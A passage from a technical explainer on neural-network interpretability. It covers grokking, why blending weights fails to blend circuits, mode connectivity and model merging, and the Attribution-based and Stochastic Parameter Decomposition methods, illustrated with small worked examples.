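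Shah suggested testing whether a much higher learning rate speeds up the rest of grokking, as it should if the network only needs to strengthen a circuit it has already found. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the grokking phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's experiment, a tenfold increase stopped the network from generalising fully, while a fiftyfold increase helped. On modular division, Lieberum found that a fivefold increase worked well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress if he made it after grokking had begun. Shah accepted that this counted against his account. It doesn't support Pope's account either, since Pope had argued that faster convergence would fit both.

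Ungrokking is harder for Pope's hypothesis to explain. With 500 training examples, the general circuit still serves all 500 and each memorised answer serves only one, yet the network goes back to memorising. The hypothesis also depends on how you count circuits. If all the memorised answers count as one circuit, as in Varma and colleagues' model, that circuit serves just as many training examples as the general one.

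Later work by Odonnat and colleagues gives a related idea some support. They trained a transformer to add the first five numbers in a longer sequence. Its attention to the irrelevant numbers rose and fell during training, while its attention to the first five tended to grow until it dominated. They concluded that circuits that help on every input eventually dominate. They also noted that one update can strengthen several circuits at once, so the dominant circuit's growth need not weaken the others at every step.

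### Competition in later work

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present grokking as a competition between circuits of different efficiency. Much recent research studies how long the competition takes, which doesn't require locating the circuits. For *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the amount of data made them generalise about four times as fast, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times as fast. Kataria also found a sharp boundary, at a weight decay of around 1, between settings that lead to grokking and settings that don't. This boundary may still be consistent with the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit wins, because a network that would have grokked later counts as a failure if training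 stops too soon.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a race in which memorising takes exponentially longer as the training data fill more of the model's capacity. Less data should therefore let smaller models memorise first and grok later. For addition modulo 197, the smallest models that grokked had about 760,000 weights when the training set contained 40% of the sums, and about 107,000 when it contained 25%.

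A network can also generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of grokking. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A transformer can predict the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for new processes. It can also identify the process and use its memorised probabilities. The transformers memorised when trained on few processes and generalised when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and memorised later.

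Gibson and colleagues traced circuits for both strategies. Both circuits use the first attention layer to attend to the preceding state. They conflict in the second attention layer, which must focus on a few relevant positions for the generalising circuit but spread its attention widely for the memorising one. Because the circuits compete over this shared layer, the network isn't simply adding two independent outputs with different strengths.

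In language models, the two kinds of circuit may not compete in this way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared circuits for correct reasoning with circuits for memorised wrong answers. The two overlapped heavily, and the generalising circuit appeared to be a subset of the memorising one. If that is right, removing the generalising circuit would also damage the memorised answers. The result relies on edge attribution patching, which can find different circuits depending on the examples used, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

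It is also unclear how far grokking extends beyond small tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed, and cites Pope's later worry that such simple tasks give biased results. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites reports of grokking in image classifiers.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a measure that is closer to the weights. It finds the directions in parameter space along which a small move leaves every training output unchanged to first order, then projects the network's parameter vector onto them. The length of this projection is q. Suppose the |x| network's only training input is 3. The projection of (1, −1, 1, 1) is then (0, −1, 0, 1), which is exactly the path through neuron 2, and q is about 1.41. Weight decay can shrink this path without affecting the training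 output. If −2 is also a training input, the network needs both paths and q is 0.

In the paper's experiments, q separated the networks that generalised from those that only fitted their training data. It is measured on the actual weights and requires no knowledge of the algorithm. But q measures only the size of the part that the training data leave free, and doesn't divide the rest between a generalising and a memorising circuit. The free directions also change as the weights change, so q has to be recomputed at every stage of training.

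## Why blending weights does not blend circuits

If circuits are directions in parameter space, you might expect to be able to mix them in any proportion. Suppose a network carries out circuit A when its parameter vector is θA and circuit B when it is θB. The blend

θ(t) = (1 − t)θA + tθB

should then contain A at strength 1 − t and B at strength t. Researchers call the move from t = 0 to t = 1 linear interpolation.

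The idea holds exactly for a network with a single weight matrix W and no nonlinear function, because the output is Wx and averaging two such matrices averages their outputs. With two or more layers, it can fail even if A and B compute the same function.

### Four failures in small networks

Swapping the two hidden neurons of the |x| network changes its parameter vector from (1, −1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1), but the network still computes |x|. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line between these vectors, the input weights are 1 − 2t and −(1 − 2t) and the output weights are still 1, so the network computes |1 − 2t||x|. This is half of |x| a quarter of the way along, and zero for every input at the midpoint. The midpoint therefore doesn't contain the circuit at any strength, even though both ends do. A layer with n neurons has n! possible orderings, and nothing makes two separate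 training runs arrive at the same one.

**Rescaling.** A neuron with input weight 1 and output weight 4 computes 4 ReLU(x), and so does one with input weight 4 and output weight 1. At the midpoint, both weights are 2.5 and the neuron computes 6.25 ReLU(x), because averaging the weights does not average their products. The weight pairs (1, 4) and (100, 0.04) also both give 4 ReLU(x), but their midpoint gives about 102 ReLU(x). *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the last two layers of a network allow such rescaling, the error on the straight line between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily high. For solutions that differ only by rescaling, limiting the size of the weights also limits the error.

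Averaging the weights of two circuits weakens both, and the loss grows with depth. Suppose circuit A computes ReLU(x) with vector (1, 0, 1, 0), and circuit B computes ReLU(−x) with vector (0, −1, 0, 1). They use separate neurons, so they can't interfere. But their midpoint, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), computes |x|/4 instead of |x|/2, the average of their outputs, because each path multiplies two halved weights. In general, the blend (1 − t)A + tB leaves A with strength (1 − t)² and B with strength t². By the c^κ rule, a midpoint in a ten-layer network would leave each circuit at 1/1,024 of its strength.

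Doubling all the weights at the midpoint fixes this failure, because it gives θA + θB, which computes |x|. For circuits on separate neurons, the natural way to combine parameter vectors is to add them, not average them.

**Sharing.** Now let A carry x1 to y1 and B carry x2 to y2 through the same hidden neuron, as in the earlier example with four paths. At the midpoint, all four weights are 0.5, so the input (1, 0) gives the output (0.25, 0.25). On this input, A alone gives (1, 0) and B alone gives (0, 0), so the average of their outputs is (0.5, 0). The 0.25 at y2 comes from a path that takes its input weight from A and its output weight from B. This unwanted path and the one from x2 to y1 each have strength t(1 − t), which at the midpoint equals the strength of the paths for A and B. Doubling the weights doesn't help here, since it strengthens the wanted and unwanted paths by the same factor.

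The failures arise because weights in different layers multiply each other and because neurons switch on and off. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, separate these two effects by splitting a network's response to a change in its weights into three parts. The first is the first-order effect, which treats each weight's change on its own. The second contains the products of changes in different layers, calculated as if no neuron's slope changed. The remainder comes from changes in those slopes.

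In the rescaling example, the input weight rises by 3t and the output weight falls by 3t. The first-order effect on the output's coefficient is 4×3t − 1×3t = 9t, the product of the two changes is −9t², and the neuron responds to the same sign of x throughout. At the midpoint, the coefficient is 4 + 4.5 − 2.25 = 6.25. In the relabelling example, by contrast, only one layer changes, so there is no product of changes, and the output recovers after the midpoint only because each neuron starts responding to the other sign of x.

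Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that in small image classifiers, the products account for most of the nonlinear response throughout training. But their main comparison used changes of only 1% of each layer's norm. Interpolating between two separately trained networks changes the weights far more, and switching may matter more there.

### Blending outputs instead

A blend of outputs, a·A(x) + (1 − a)·B(x), has none of these problems. It contains A at strength a by definition. Varma and colleagues' model of grokking has this form, since it adds the logits of two circuits rather than their weights. However, a network may not be able to get from one circuit to the other by blending their outputs.

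Two commenters on Pope's post argued about this in 2022. One of them, who drew on experience with digital hardware, could not see how to turn a cascaded-adder multiplier into a Karatsuba multiplier in small steps without making it worse along the way. A cascaded-adder multiplier adds up shifted copies of one number, while Karatsuba's method splits both numbers in half and combines three smaller products. The other commenter replied that a sufficiently large network could compute

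a·cascaded(x, y) + (1 − a)·Karatsuba(x, y)

and lower a from 1 to 0. Both methods give 42 for 6 × 7, so every blend of them does too. This requires that the two algorithms share no parameters, as the commenter acknowledged. The commenter also thought it unlikely that a network would develop both spontaneously.

The hardware commenter objected that this was not moving from A to B but "pruning from A+B to B". The objection is correct because the network at a = 1 already contains a complete Karatsuba multiplier, disconnected from the output. You can do the same with the |x| network if you give it four hidden neurons, two in the original order and two in the swapped order. Changing the output weights in a straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1) keeps the output equal to |x| throughout. This works where relabelling failed because the network has twice as many neurons and only its output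 weights change.

A network that starts with only A has to build B first. If it has enough spare neurons, it can do this without raising the loss, because neurons with an output weight of zero don't affect the output. It can then shift the output from A to B and erase A. The path has bends, but the loss is constant along it.

The gradient doesn't push training along the first part of that path, because changing a neuron's input weights has no effect on the loss while its output weight is exactly zero. So a path around the barrier exists, but training may not follow it. The hardware commenter also doubted that having many parameters is enough. A memory chip has millions of connections, and changing any one of them makes it worse, although changing many together might improve it.

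In Nanda and colleagues' network, weight decay removed the memorising circuit only after the generalising one had largely formed, so the late stage of grokking looks like pruning from A + B to B. A blend of outputs is a fair description of that stage, but it does not explain how the network built the generalising circuit.

### Curved and straight paths between trained networks

Networks that perform well are often connected by a path along which the loss stays low. This is called mode connectivity, and if the path is a straight line, linear mode connectivity. The usual measure of how badly a straight line fails is the loss barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines it as the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

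barrier = max over t of { L(θ(t)) − [(1 − t)L(θA) + tL(θB)] }.

For the swapped |x| networks, with squared error and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the barrier is 1/3, which is also the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

In 2018, two groups reported that simple curves of nearly constant loss connect trained networks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that one well-known early example, a pair of ImageNet classifiers, did not involve fully separate training, because both networks started from the same pretrained model. Connecting networks with a straight line is harder. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight lines commonly keep the loss low when the networks shared the early part of their training, or when researchers first align the networks using symmetries such as the reordering of neurons.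 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, with the right reordering, a low-loss straight line connects any two networks that stochastic gradient descent finds.

The circuit can change along a low-loss path. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether such paths also connect networks that rely on different properties of the input. They treated each image as generated from independent attributes, such as object shape and background. A network is invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute doesn't raise the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

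This definition can be tested without finding any circuits, but it is much coarser than comparing circuits. By this definition, the two multipliers are mechanistically similar because both depend only on the same two numbers.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. The box's position indicated the class. A ResNet-18 image classifier trained on these photographs relied on the box, while one trained on the plain photographs ignored it. Both did well on photographs with boxes. The researchers could tell them apart by moving the box at random, which reduced only the first network's accuracy, or by replacing the photograph and leaving the box in place.

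They trained a third parameter vector to set how a path between the two networks bends, and easily found a curve along which performance on the training task stayed high. The straight line had a barrier, even after they reordered the neurons to match. The curved path didn't preserve performance on the altered images, and the networks along it did not all rely on the same attributes.

### From a barrier to a difference in mechanism

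Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss straight line connects them, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. Their fine-tuning experiments support this. They took networks that relied on the box and trained them further on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks learned to ignore the box. A barrier also appeared, even with a small learning rate, when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training data.

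They then used the connection in reverse, fine-tuning a network while deliberately creating a barrier between it and the original. They also trained the network to represent photographs the same way with or without boxes. In one test, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and they had 2,500 plain images for fine-tuning.

| Accuracy on test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | With the barrier method |
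|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Original box, different photograph | 90.1% | 8.75% |

The last row counts an answer as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

Without the barrier, the other part of the method still raised accuracy with a randomly placed box to 69.3%, so the barrier doesn't explain all of this improvement. Leaving it out mattered more on a harder set of images with 100 classes, where the equivalent accuracy fell from 36.4% to 17.5%. A barrier alone also doesn't determine which new mechanism the network learns. On another dataset, some networks trained with only the barrier appeared to learn to avoid the answer suggested by the misleading clue instead of ignoring the clue.

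The conjecture needs its condition about symmetries because the swapped and rescaled networks have barriers between them even though they contain the same circuit. The condition is hard to check, since finding the best reordering of neurons is computationally intractable in general. Lubana and colleagues used an approximate method that matches one layer at a time, so if it fails to remove a barrier, a better reordering might still exist.

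They did not correct for rescaling, because training with weight decay tends to keep the sizes of adjacent layers in balance. This is reasonable for the networks they trained, but other symmetries can matter in transformers. Zhao and colleagues note that an attention head multiplies its query and key matrices directly, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse does not change what the head computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* reports that accounting for such symmetries can reduce or eliminate barriers. A barrier that remains after neurons are reordered may therefore still be due to the choice of coordinates.

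Lubana and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture for a network with one hidden layer. In that setting, a straight line of zero loss requires corresponding neurons to be active on the same inputs, and networks that use attributes of different complexity can't meet this condition. But the proof fixes the output weights, which rules out three of the four failures above. Matching patterns of activity are not enough for linear connectivity in more general networks, although the researchers remark that they are. The two rescaled neurons are both active exactly when x is positive, yet their midpoint computes 6.25 ReLU(x) instead of 4 ReLU(x).

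The multipliers suggest a harder test of the conjecture. Suppose two networks used different methods, and each had just enough neurons to implement its own. There would probably be a barrier between them, and we wouldn't expect any symmetry to turn one method into the other. Yet the networks would count as mechanistically similar, so a barrier would contradict the conjecture. Without a finer definition of "mechanism", we can't use barriers to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm.

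A low-loss line between two networks also doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Take a network that computes w1x1 + w2x2, and suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the right answer, and so does every point on the line between them. But the first network uses only x1 and the second uses only x2. If the inputs later differ, say (3, 5), these networks output 3 and 5, while the midpoint outputs 4. In this example, blending the weights does blend the mechanisms, since the midpoint contains each at half strength.

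Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases and expect them when the two mechanisms are about equally complex. A low barrier after reordering may also depend on only part of each network. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) cites an analysis in which a common matching method works by aligning the dominant singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions along which those matrices act most strongly. Smaller circuits could remain unaligned without raising the loss much.

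### Why versions of one model are easier to blend

Blending weights is much more reliable between versions of the same model, partly because their weights are close together. Suppose a neuron has input and output weights (2, 2), so it computes 4 ReLU(x). Two separate runs of further training change the weights to (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1), which both compute 4.2 ReLU(x). Their midpoint computes 4.2025 ReLU(x), an error of 0.0025 in the coefficient. If the changes are ten times larger, the two versions are (3, 2) and (2, 3), which both compute 6 ReLU(x). Their midpoint computes 6.25 ReLU(x), so the error is 0.25, a hundred times larger.

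Zhao and colleagues derived a related bound for two solutions a distance D apart that are connected by a curve of constant loss with greatest curvature k. If kD is small, every point on the straight line between the solutions is within about kD²/8 of a point with that same loss, so halving D reduces the bound to a quarter.

Distance is only one of the reasons. Lanzillotta and Hofmann copied partly trained networks and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. Loss stayed low along the line between most pairs of copies, but it rose much more between separately trained networks. The researchers also looked for directions in parameter space that leave the outputs unchanged. In one small classifier, they could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along ordinary directions before the outputs changed noticeably. In convolutional networks, two copies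 shared about 60% of these directions if they separated at epoch 50 and about 75% if they separated at epoch 250.

This could explain why the copies are easy to connect, though Lanzillotta and Hofmann call that part of their work preliminary. They also found that outputs on test images could vary noticeably along a line even when the loss and the number of mistakes hardly changed. Low loss on a line therefore doesn't show that the networks on it compute the same function, let alone use the same circuits.

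### Merging language models

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models without further training. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two pairs of Qwen3 language models. Each pair has an Instruct model, which usually answers directly, and a Thinking model, which writes out long chains of reasoning first. The difference between the two models' parameter vectors was 7.9% as long as the Instruct model's vector for the 4-billion-weight pair, and 3.8% as long for the 30-billion-weight pair. Two earlier pairs that had merged successfully differed by only about 0.6%.

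Lan and colleagues therefore thought there might be a barrier, but the weighted averages worked, and none failed badly. Giving the Thinking model more weight generally produced longer answers and better results on reasoning tasks.

Another of their tests shows how much the direction matters. They discarded a random half of the differences between the models' weights and doubled the rest, which nearly destroyed the models' ability to use language. If a weight differs by d, this procedure changes it by either 0 or 2d, which is d − d or d + d. The result is the other model plus an extra change with random signs, as large as the original difference. Moving the same distance along the straight line between the models doesn't cause this damage. The models must therefore differ in an unusually harmless direction, which their closeness would not explain.

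In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) interpret similar measurements differently. They report that Instruct and Thinking models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer and conclude that the models lie in the same low-loss region. The similarity is compatible with the distances that Lan and colleagues found, since two vectors of equal length that differ by 7.9% have a cosine similarity of 0.997. But cosine similarity doesn't establish linear mode connectivity, which requires testing the blended models.

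Yang and colleagues did test them, on five sets of mathematics problems. For the 4-billion-weight pair, the averages were:

| Weight on the Thinking model | Accuracy | Responses that count as thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% |

A blended model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. Thinking is absent at a blending weight of 0.3 and almost always present at 0.7, where the blend is also more accurate than either original model. Lan and colleagues also found that, within certain ranges, a small change in the blending weight shifted a model's behaviour substantially.

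Yang and colleagues also tested a pair of models with 7 billion weights. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the midpoint wrote an average of 15,330 tokens per answer, compared with 1,470 for the direct model and 17,887 for the reasoning model. But it solved only 20% of the problems, the same as the direct model, while the reasoning model solved 43.3%. If the midpoint simply contained each model's reasoning circuit at half strength, there would be no obvious reason for its answers to be so much longer than the direct model's without being more accurate.

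Lan and colleagues suggest that a blended model is like an intermediate checkpoint from the training that turns a direct model into a thinking one. On that account, the blending weight selects a stage of training rather than a mixture of two circuits. This comparison fits the sudden changes in behaviour, which training can also produce, but it doesn't identify what changes inside the model. *ThinkSwitch* (2026), which also blends direct and thinking models, makes what it calls a local assumption, that useful behaviour survives between related checkpoints from one model family, not between arbitrary models.

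### What small changes can reveal about circuits

Suppose two fine-tuned versions differ from the original parameter vector θ0 by δA and δB. If the changes are small enough, then for moderate values of a and b,

output at θ0 + aδA + bδB ≈ output at θ0 + a × (effect of δA) + b × (effect of δB).

The effects of small weight changes do roughly add up, which helps explain why adding and subtracting task vectors can work. In the example with weights (2, 2), the changes (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) each add 0.2 to the output's coefficient. Together they add 0.41, close to the sum of 0.4.

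Finding that two weight changes have additive effects does not show which directions are circuits, because the effects of any sufficiently small changes add. If the effects of δA and δB add, so do those of δA + r and δB − r for any small vector r, and the total change is the same. Additivity shows that the network is nearly linear over that distance, but it is no evidence that either change corresponds to a separate part of the network.

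A change that adds a capability also needn't contain the circuit for it. If you use (0.1, 0) as a network's entire parameter vector, the output weight is zero and the network computes nothing. Adding this change at (2, 2) has an effect only because the output weight there is already nonzero. Similarly, the difference between an Instruct model and a Thinking model might mostly adjust when existing circuits are active. The rapid rise in thinking between weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would fit that explanation but doesn't establish it.

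Good behaviour under small weight changes does not guarantee that you can remove a whole circuit by moving in a straight line through parameter space. A circuit's parameter vector may be much longer than the difference between the weights of two fine-tuned models. Even when circuits use separate neurons, subtracting half of one circuit's vector can leave it at a quarter of its strength instead of half, as in the two-layer |x| network.

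## A circuit as a direction in parameter space

The failures of interpolation show that you often can't turn a circuit down smoothly by moving in a straight line through parameter space, but the view that circuits are vectors in that space doesn't require that you can. Braun and colleagues, who argued for this view in January 2025, require moving along a circuit's vector to have no effect only on inputs that don't use the circuit. In their example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers may help to store the fact, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but on all other inputs you should be able to subtract the whole vector without any effect.

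### The argument

Braun and colleagues call the parts they are looking for mechanisms. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training writes a network's mechanisms into its parameter vector.
2. A mechanism may span several neurons, attention heads or layers.
3. On any given input, the network uses only a few of its mechanisms.

They conclude that a mechanism is a vector in parameter space that you can remove on inputs that don't use it.

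Gradient descent changes only the parameter vector, so whatever the network has learned must be in that vector, but it doesn't follow that the vector divides into parts. You can write any vector as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. The training steps don't single one out, because each step averages over many examples and may change several mechanisms at once.

There is good evidence that mechanisms can span several units, such as the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog neurons. This counts against looking for mechanisms among directions in activation space, since each belongs to a single layer, but not against subgraphs in general, which can also cover many neurons and layers. Unlike a subgraph, a parameter vector can include just part of a weight. Parameter vectors can also handle features with more than one dimension. For example, some language models represent the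 days of the week as points on a circle, and one parameter vector can act on both dimensions of the circle at once.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that most mechanisms are idle. Weights can be idle because they read from a direction in which the current activations are zero, or because they lead into a ReLU neuron that is off. At x = 3, neuron 2 of the |x| network is off, so the path (0, −1, 0, 1) has no effect on the output. In their later work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They argue that otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

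That argument overlooks parts that a network uses on every input. Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition uses its five key frequencies on every sum, yet dividing it by frequency explains a great deal about how it works. When Filan asked about networks of this kind in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey, one of Braun's co-authors, said that their method might return the whole network as one component, which he was willing to accept. Being used on different inputs is only one way for a network to have parts, so a search based on that criterion will miss parts of other kinds.

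What counts as a separate mechanism also depends on the inputs. Filan gave the example of a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever someone drives it. A method applied only to ordinary driving has no basis for separating them. Sharkey agreed that the inputs have to include cases in which two mechanisms can be distinguished, and thought this unavoidable because a network's behavior depends on its input.

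### Between the network and zero

A mechanism should do less than the whole network but more than nothing. Braun and colleagues therefore look for vectors "in between" the network's parameter vector and the zero vector. In a footnote, they suggest this could mean that the vector is shorter than the network's and has a positive cosine similarity with it.

If a network is the sum of perpendicular parts, each part meets this definition. The path through neuron 1 of the |x| network, (1, 0, 1, 0), has length 1.41, compared with 2 for the whole network, and their cosine similarity is 0.71. But the vector (1, 0, 0, 1) has the same length and cosine similarity. It combines the input weight of one neuron with the output weight of the other, so it computes zero for every input.

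The definition can also exclude a genuine part of the network. Suppose circuit A is (1, 0) and circuit B is (−2, 5), so the network is (−1, 5). The cosine similarity between A and the network is −0.2, because B's contribution to the first weight is larger than A's and has the opposite sign. Braun and colleagues allow circuits to contribute to a weight with opposite signs, so they can't treat this definition as a strict condition. Their method doesn't enforce it, and instead uses other requirements to pick out the right vectors.

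### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), a method from Braun and colleagues, starts with a chosen number of random vectors called parameter components, P₁ to P_C. Each has one entry for every network weight being decomposed. Training adjusts the components to satisfy three requirements while the network stays fixed.

The components must add up to the network's weights. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the network's parameter vector θ* and the sum of all the components P_c.

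Only a few components should be needed for each input. To find out which ones matter for input x, APD computes the gradient of every output with respect to all the weights, then takes its dot product with each component. The component's attribution is

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² ),

where ∇f_o(x) is the gradient of output o. For the |x| network at x = 3, the gradient is (3, 0, 3, 0). The path through neuron 1 gets an attribution of 6 and the path through neuron 2 gets 0. That is the right order, but removing the first path would lower the output by only 3. The gradient gives twice that figure because the path multiplies two weights.

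APD then keeps the k components with the highest attributions, adds them up, and runs the network with this sum as its weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this run's output and the network's original output. In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

Finally, each component should be simple, which Braun and colleagues define as having matrices of low rank. Any matrix can be written as a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. The rank is the number of pieces, and their strengths are called singular values. The simplicity loss raises each singular value of the active components to a power p, usually below 1, and sums the results. If p = 0.5, one piece of strength 2 adds 1.41 to the loss, while two pieces of strength 1 add 2,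 so the loss is lower when the same total strength is in fewer pieces.

The total is

loss = faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity,

where β and α set the importance of the last two terms. Without the simplicity loss, a single component equal to the whole network would be a perfect solution.

The losses approximately implement an older idea, that the best explanation is the one with the shortest description. With 1,024 components, describing an active component takes 10 bits to identify it, plus α bits for the strength of each of its rank-one pieces. Merging two pieces into one component shortens the description by 10 bits whenever they act together, but adds α bits for the idle piece whenever one acts alone. With α = 20, merging therefore shortens the description overall only if the pieces act together more than twice as often as one acts without the other. The size of a mechanism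 thus depends partly on the choice of α. As α grows, every component ends up with rank one, and at α = 0 they all merge back into the original network.

A computation spread over two layers can have a higher total rank than the same computation in one layer. Counting ranks therefore biases the method against mechanisms that span layers, even though such mechanisms motivated it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on layers.

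Braun and colleagues also describe a way to cheat, using a set of small expert networks that are each good at one task but have nothing to do with how the original network works. Adding one extra component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the experts, makes the components add up to the network, and a single expert is enough for each input. To exclude such cases, they say that you should be able to remove the idle components partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output. The cheat fails this test because removing some of the idle experts but not the extra component ruins the output. However, APD never tests these combinations during training and instead relies on the attributions being a close enough approximation.

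### Results on the three toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks where they believed they knew the right answer.

The simplest was Elhage and colleagues' superposition network, which compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix stores one feature. If only one feature is present, the other columns aren't used, so the mechanisms should be the five columns. APD found them with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, and with 0.996 in a larger version that has 40 features in ten dimensions. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can't find all the columns, because they produce at most two pieces in the small network and ten in the large one. However, APD's columns were only 89% of the correct length in the small network and 94% in the large one.

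Another network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. It spread each of these functions over several neurons that other functions also used. It may not compute in superposition, however, because of the loophole that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later closed. APD started with 130 components, because some usually become useless during training, and found one for each function. Removing a random half of the components raised the error only a little if the ones responsible for the active inputs were kept, but much more if they were among those removed. Some components also partly handled a second input, so removing them harmed the output for that input when it shouldn't have.

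The last network did the same task with 25 neurons in each of two layers. APD again found components for single functions, and these used neurons in both layers. This is the best support for the claim that one vector can capture a mechanism that no single layer contains. The result was less clean, though, because more components served two inputs.

These tests show that APD can find the right parts when someone already knows what they are. Sharkey told Filan that the team had chosen k by searching for values that gave the known answer, which wouldn't be possible for a language model. Filan also worried that the tests were about representation rather than computation, since almost every component matched one input. Sharkey shared the concern and suggested adding a rotation to the middle of the superposition network. Every input would need the whole rotation, so a good method should find the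 rotation as one component, alongside the components for the features.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

In June 2025, the same group ran a version of that test that replaced the rotation with an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. APD failed the test, but SPD, the replacement introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), passed.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which are much smaller than APD's components. Each subcomponent needs only a reading direction and a writing direction, whereas a thousand APD components for a model with 67 million weights would contain 67 billion numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as the superposition network requires. A mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers then has to be assembled from subcomponents that are active together. In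 the toy models, the researchers could do this by eye.

SPD also replaces attributions with a direct test of removal. For each input, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is the lowest fraction of its full strength to which you can reduce it without changing the output. You can remove the subcomponent entirely if g = 0, weaken it by up to 5% if g = 0.95, and not weaken it at all if g = 1. Measuring g exactly would take too many tests, so SPD trains a small neural network to predict it from how strongly the current activations match the subcomponent's reading direction.

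During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore lies somewhere between g and 1. One loss compares the output of the masked network with the original output, and another does the same while masking only one layer at a time. A faithfulness loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The last loss adds up all the values of g, each raised to a power p. Without it, SPD could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

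In the |x| network, we can multiply both weights of the path through neuron 2 by the same mask m. The parameter vector is then (1, −m, 1, m), which moves in a straight line as m falls from 1 to 0. The network computes ReLU(x) + m² ReLU(−x), so along this line the output at x = 3 stays at 3, while the output at x = −2 is 2m², which falls from 2 to 0.

SPD requires the output to stay constant along straight lines in parameter space, but only for parts that the input doesn't use. If two parts are unused, the output must stay constant over a square of possible masks, and if three are unused, over a cube. SPD doesn't constrain what a part does at half strength while it is in use, so the barriers between trained networks aren't evidence against it. When circuits share neurons, the output can stay only roughly constant, because removing an unused circuit also removes its interference.

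#### What changed in the results

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the earlier tests with less tuning and got more accurate components. In the superposition networks, the components' lengths were now within about 1% of the correct values. When they added an identity matrix, SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can sum to it. The network used both on nearly every input. Many activation-based methods would split such a matrix into finer pieces if given more pieces to use, but SPD can't do so without failing to match the weights or raising the total importance.

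SPD also corrected one of APD's results. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD had split the matrix that leads out of the neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were all active on every input, which means that the matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50. The matrix that leads into the neurons did have 100 separate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD got the output matrix wrong because k was badly chosen. Braun and colleagues had seen the 100 components as a success, which suggests that a decomposition is easy to misjudge even for a network this small.

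SPD's results also depend on a setting, the strength of its penalty on importance. If the penalty is too weak, one input activates many subcomponents of the input matrix. If it is too strong, SPD breaks the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, much as APD did, and the importances fall well below 1. The second error can be detected because the masked network no longer reproduces the original output well. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this setting needs far less precise tuning than k. They also applied SPD to a network with 51 neurons over three layers, which APD couldn't handle, although the results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

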